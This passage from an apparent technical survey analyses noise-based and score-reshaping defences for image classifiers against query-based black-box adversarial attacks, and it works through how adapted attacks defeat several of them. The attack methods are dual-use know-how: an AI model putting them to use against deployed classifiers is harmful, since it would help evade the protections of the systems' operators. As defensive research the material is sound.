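The step size matters as much as the noise. The table shows how many comparisons an attacker can make at the 84% level with 10,000 queries. Without noise, the same queries allow 5,000 comparisons.

| Change in score per step | Pairs needed | Comparisons in 10,000 queries |
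|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 25 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 8 | 625 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 2,500 |

Doubling the noise quadruples the number of queries an attack needs. The attacker can cancel this increase by doubling the step size, as long as the score keeps changing at the same rate over the longer step. Noise can stop an attacker with a tight query limit, but it can only delay one without such a limit.

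The noise is larger for NAC. With $\sigma = 1$, the difference between two noisy logit margins has a standard deviation of 2, so an attacker needs 40,000 pairs of queries for a step that changes the margin by 0.01 and 400 pairs for one that changes it by 0.1.

These figures somewhat overstate the number of queries an attacker needs, because estimating a gradient doesn't require measuring each direction accurately. Measuring 200 directions once each reduces the noise in the estimate as much as measuring one direction 200 times, and it explores more of the image.

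### Aithal and Li's study

In *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, Aithal and Li (2021) add Gaussian noise to the softmax probabilities instead of the logits. They judge the defence by the attack's success rate, the number of queries and the distortion of the final image.

Aithal and Li's main analysis concerns NES, a targeted attack designed to raise the target's probability $F_t$. It queries the points $x + \beta u$ and $x - \beta u$ on either side of the image and uses the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Early in an attack, a small step barely changes $F_t$; the average change on their CIFAR-10 network was 0.0002. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the formula above gives 5,000 pairs, which agrees with their estimate that the noise multiplies the number of queries by about 5,000. They estimate a factor of nine million for MNIST and tens of billions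 for ImageNet, where the changes are smaller still. Accuracy on clean images hardly fell for any $\sigma$ up to 0.02.

The analysis assumes that the noise $v$ is small enough for $\log(1+v) \approx v$. But the attack takes the logarithm of $F_t + v$, so the approximation holds only when $v$ is small relative to $F_t$. On the CIFAR-10 network, the average probability of a class other than the top one was 0.001. Noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ is ten times larger and would make the returned "probability" of such a class negative on 46% of queries. The large multipliers are therefore rough extrapolations.

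In the experiments, Aithal and Li replaced negative values with their absolute values. They also raised the original top class's score until it was the highest again, except in tests of attacks with access to only the label. The table shows success rates for targeted attacks with access to the scores.

| Attack | No noise | $\sigma = 10^{-6}$ | $\sigma = 10^{-4}$ | $\sigma = 10^{-2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
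| ZOO, CIFAR-10 | 97.0% | 20.7% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| AutoZOOM, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 70.4% | 42.1% | 19.6% |
| NES, ImageNet | 100% | 80% | 20% | 2% |

ZOO and AutoZOOM also estimate gradients from scores. Noise of one millionth defeats most ZOO attacks, which suggests that ZOO relied on extremely small differences in the scores. Aithal and Li kept every attack's default settings. They argue that larger steps would make the gradient estimate less accurate, but report no test of this. Their own upper limit on the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square of the step size, so a step ten times larger could help the attacks a great deal.

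Repeating each query 1,000 times and averaging the answers raised AutoZOOM's success on CIFAR-10 from 19.6% to 29.7% at $\sigma = 0.01$. Averaging 1,000 answers should divide the noise by about 32, and the success rates at lower noise levels suggest that this would raise success to about 37%. Taking the absolute value of the noisy probabilities may explain part of the shortfall. If the target's true probability doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, the average returned value rises by only about 0.00012, roughly an eighth of the true change.

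The other two measures, query count and distortion, need careful interpretation. Aithal and Li count queries only for successful attacks. The average for NES on ImageNet fell from 80,577 to 2,870 at $\sigma = 0.01$, probably because the attack succeeded only on the easiest images. The distortion of those images was 45 times larger than without noise. Some of the NES images were completely black but still counted as successes, so the success rates may understate the protection.

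### Other ways to disturb the scores

A defender can also add the noise to the submitted image. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested this against eight query attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that a small amount neutralised most of them with almost no loss of accuracy. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, showed that the protection depends on the ratio between the defender's noise and the attacker's step. On a linear network, this is because the same slope scales the effect of both on the score. The slope doesn't scale output noise, which therefore protects best where the score is nearly flat. Qin and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on noisy images so that it could tolerate more noise.

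*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) puts the noise inside the network and recommends adding it at the second-to-last layer. An attacker with the weights could remove this noise, as with the noise layers in the previous section, but a query-only attacker doesn't have the weights.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by the same random positive number $m$, drawn anew for each query. This changes the network's reported confidence but not the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

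*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022), or AAA, changes the logits without randomness so that the top class's lead follows a misleading curve. In the simplest version, AAA-linear, the reported lead rises as the true lead falls within each interval of length 6. When an attacker cuts the true lead from 5 to 2, the reported lead rises from 1 to 4, so the attack appears to be failing. AAA-sine replaces the straight segments with a wave that misleads the attacker only in places.

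Dashtbani and colleagues compared these defences on a CIFAR-10 network, allowing 10,000 queries and an L-infinity distance of 0.05. The logit noise is a later defence by Aithal and Li. Calibration error is the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy. The last column gives the highest success rate Dashtbani and colleagues obtained with an attack adapted to the defence.

| Defence | Accuracy lost (points) | Calibration error | Square attack | Adapted Square attack |
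|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.7% | 100% | – |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 0.8 | 3.0% | 89.8% | 97.0% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 3.4 | 4.5% | 79.0% | 94.9% |
| Feature noise | 0.6 | 2.7% | 70.9% | 86.6% |
| Logit noise | 0.4 | 2.6% | 66.2% | 88.9% |
| Random logit scaling | 0 | 4.5% | 43.1% | 75.7% |
| AAA-sine | 0 | 2.2% | 45.8% | 81.4% |

Logit noise did well on this network but not on every network. On ImageNet it lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, and the ordinary Square attack still succeeded on 87.8% of images. AAA-sine slightly improved calibration, but it has to run a small optimisation for every answer.

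### Attacks adapted to noise and scaling

For the random defences, the adapted attack averages several answers to each query. Against logit noise, it succeeded 69.9% of the time with 10 answers per query, 88.9% with 50 and 84.4% with 100. The drop at 100 is expected under a fixed query limit, because repeating each query more often leaves fewer attack steps.

Without averaging, extra queries help much less. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 queries increased the Square attack's success against logit noise from 62.2% to 67.1%, and against the widest range of random scaling from 44.5% to 46.2%. Dashtbani and colleagues attribute the small increase for scaling to genuine robustness, but it is more likely that the attack gets stuck. If the attack stores the best score so far, one lucky draw can set a score that real improvements never beat, much as lucky draws probably misled the Carlini-Wagner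 attack on NAC. Averaging avoids this problem, which would explain how success could then reach 75.7%.

Random scaling also has a weakness that averaging does not exploit. In the three-class example, the logits are 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5, so the top class leads the others by 1.5 and 3.5. Multiplying by $m = 2$ makes these leads 3 and 7, and $m = 10$ makes them 15 and 35. Their ratio is 0.43 every time:

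$$\frac{m(Z_1 - Z_2)}{m(Z_1 - Z_3)} = \frac{Z_1 - Z_2}{Z_1 - Z_3}$$

An attacker who minimises this ratio can ignore the random number, and the ratio reaches zero when the second class ties with the first. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the system returns the scaled logits, so the attacker can compute the ratio from a single query. If the system returns only probabilities, their logarithms give the same ratio, unless a large $m$ makes the smaller probabilities round to zero. They did not test this attack, so 75.7% is probably too low. Independent noise on each logit does not cancel in this way.

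### Attacks on reshaped scores

AAA-linear fails once the attacker knows to look for rising scores instead of falling ones. AAA-sine was meant to prevent this, but two groups broke it in 2026 with nearly the same method, which reverses the search's direction when it stops making progress and continues until it stops again. Dashtbani and colleagues raised the Square attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) reduced AAA-sine's accuracy under attack from 52.4% to 36.8% on an ImageNet network, and AAA-linear's from 73.4% to 22.2%.

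Fu and colleagues' own defence, DLD, breaks the curve into narrow strips that alternate between two branches. The displayed lead rises with the true lead on the upper branch and falls as the true lead rises on the lower one. They tested DLD against four versions of the Square attack, each limited to 2,500 queries. The table gives accuracy on images that the same ImageNet network originally labelled correctly. Annealing means that the attack sometimes accepts a worse score, but does so less often as the search goes on.

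| Version of the attack | No defence | Input noise, 0.02 | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reversing | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Random exploration | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

DLD has the best worst-case result, at 60.9%. But this figure comes from annealing, which left even the undefended network with 58.1%, so it is a weak attack in general. None of the four versions averages its answers, which also makes input noise look more effective than it is.

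Nor do any of them use the formula for DLD, which an attacker should know under Kerckhoffs' principle. With Fu and colleagues' settings, a true lead $\ell$ between 0 and 6 appears as

$$1.8 + 0.7\,\ell \quad \text{(upper branch)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1.8 - 0.3\,\ell \quad \text{(lower branch)}$$

The attacker can tell which branch a score comes from, contrary to what Fu and colleagues argue, because the upper branch gives values from 1.8 to 6 and the lower one gives values from 0 to 1.8. A score of 0.9 means the true lead is (1.8 − 0.9)/0.3 = 3, and a score of 3.9 means it is (3.9 − 1.8)/0.7 = 3. The same method works in every later interval, so an attacker who knows two settings can undo DLD from a single answer. A defender could keep the settings secret, but they are only two numbers, and the jumps in the returned scores may reveal them.

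*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) describes the newest defence of this kind. The defence uses the network's gradients to choose scores that point the attacker in a wrong direction, while keeping the top label and limiting the total change in the probabilities. The paper reports better robustness than earlier defences against four attacks, with no loss of accuracy. It also argues that random outputs fail against attackers who average the outputs or make more queries. Sadeghzadeh is an author of both this paper and *Random Logit Scaling*, which had argued three months earlier that randomness gives defenders an advantage over AAA. Other groups have had almost no time to attack the new defence.

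Among the defences that Dashtbani and colleagues tested with adapted attacks, the lowest attack success rate was 72.9%, for random scaling with a narrower range of multipliers than the version in the table. DLD and gradient confusion have better reported results, but these come from their designers.

### Noise fixed for each image

Computing the noise from the image and a secret key stops an attacker from averaging it out by repeating a query, but the attacker can still get new noise by changing one pixel value by a single level. If the margin of a CIFAR-10 image rises by 10 per unit of distance in the steepest direction, such a change typically shifts the margin by less than 0.001. Averaging over 200 of these slightly altered images is therefore about as effective as repeating one query 200 times with new noise each time. Gradient estimation already uses a different image for almost every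 query, so keeping the noise constant for each image barely affects it.

Giving all nearby images the same noise doesn't solve the problem either. If $x$ and $x + \mu u$ share the noise $\eta$, then

$$\big(f(x+\mu u) + \eta\big) - \big(f(x) + \eta\big) = f(x+\mu u) - f(x)$$

and the noise disappears from the difference. Noise that changes between neighbouring images averages out, and noise that stays the same cancels. A defender might choose a scale in between, but the attacker can take smaller or larger steps.

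Fu and colleagues come closest to a test by comparing DLD with a version that picks its branch at random on each query. They describe the random version as easier to bypass, but in their experiments the accuracies of the two differed by at most about two percentage points, since none of the attacks tried to exploit the randomness.

### Attackers who do without the scores

An attacker can also ignore the scores and use only the labels. Random scaling, AAA, DLD and gradient confusion offer no protection against this because they all leave the top label unchanged. Dashtbani et al. and Fu et al. both acknowledge this. However, label-only attacks can need thousands of queries, while score-based ones may need dozens.

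Noise that can change the label does interfere with these attacks. In Aithal and Li's tests on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.01$, the untargeted success rate of Sign-OPT, a label-only attack, fell from 100% to 0%. The Boundary attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and moves it towards the original, still succeeded on 88% of images, using over a million queries for each.

The noise affects labels only very close to the decision boundary. When two classes have probabilities close to one half, a logit margin of 0.1 makes their probabilities differ by 0.05, which is 3.5 times the standard deviation of the noise in that difference at $\sigma = 0.01$. If the margin rises by 10 per unit of distance, an attacker who stays 0.01 away from the boundary gets reliable labels. Attacks that fail at this noise level may therefore fail only because their steps are too small.

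NAC's noise affects a much thicker layer, but it also gives a label-only attacker extra information. Without noise, a label shows only which side of the boundary an image is on. With $\sigma = 1$, an image at a margin of −1 gets the attacker's label on 24% of runs, and one at −2 on 8%. By counting labels over 100 queries, the attacker can estimate a margin near −1 to within about 0.2.

An attacker can avoid the noisy search by training a substitute network on the defended system's answers. NAC's noise hardly changed accuracy on clean images, so it would put few wrong labels into the training data. When making adversarial examples on the substitute, the attacker can raise $\kappa$ to help them transfer and withstand the noisy layer.

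A substitute can also guide a query attack. P-RGF takes its search directions partly from a substitute network, so it relies less on the returned scores. On ImageNet, Aithal and Li's noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ reduced P-RGF's untargeted success rate from 98% to between 36% and 56%, depending on the network attacked. The same noise reduced the success rates of ZOO and SimBA, which use no substitute, to zero. Aithal and Li attribute P-RGF's remaining success partly to its strong substitute and partly to the larger distortion it allows.
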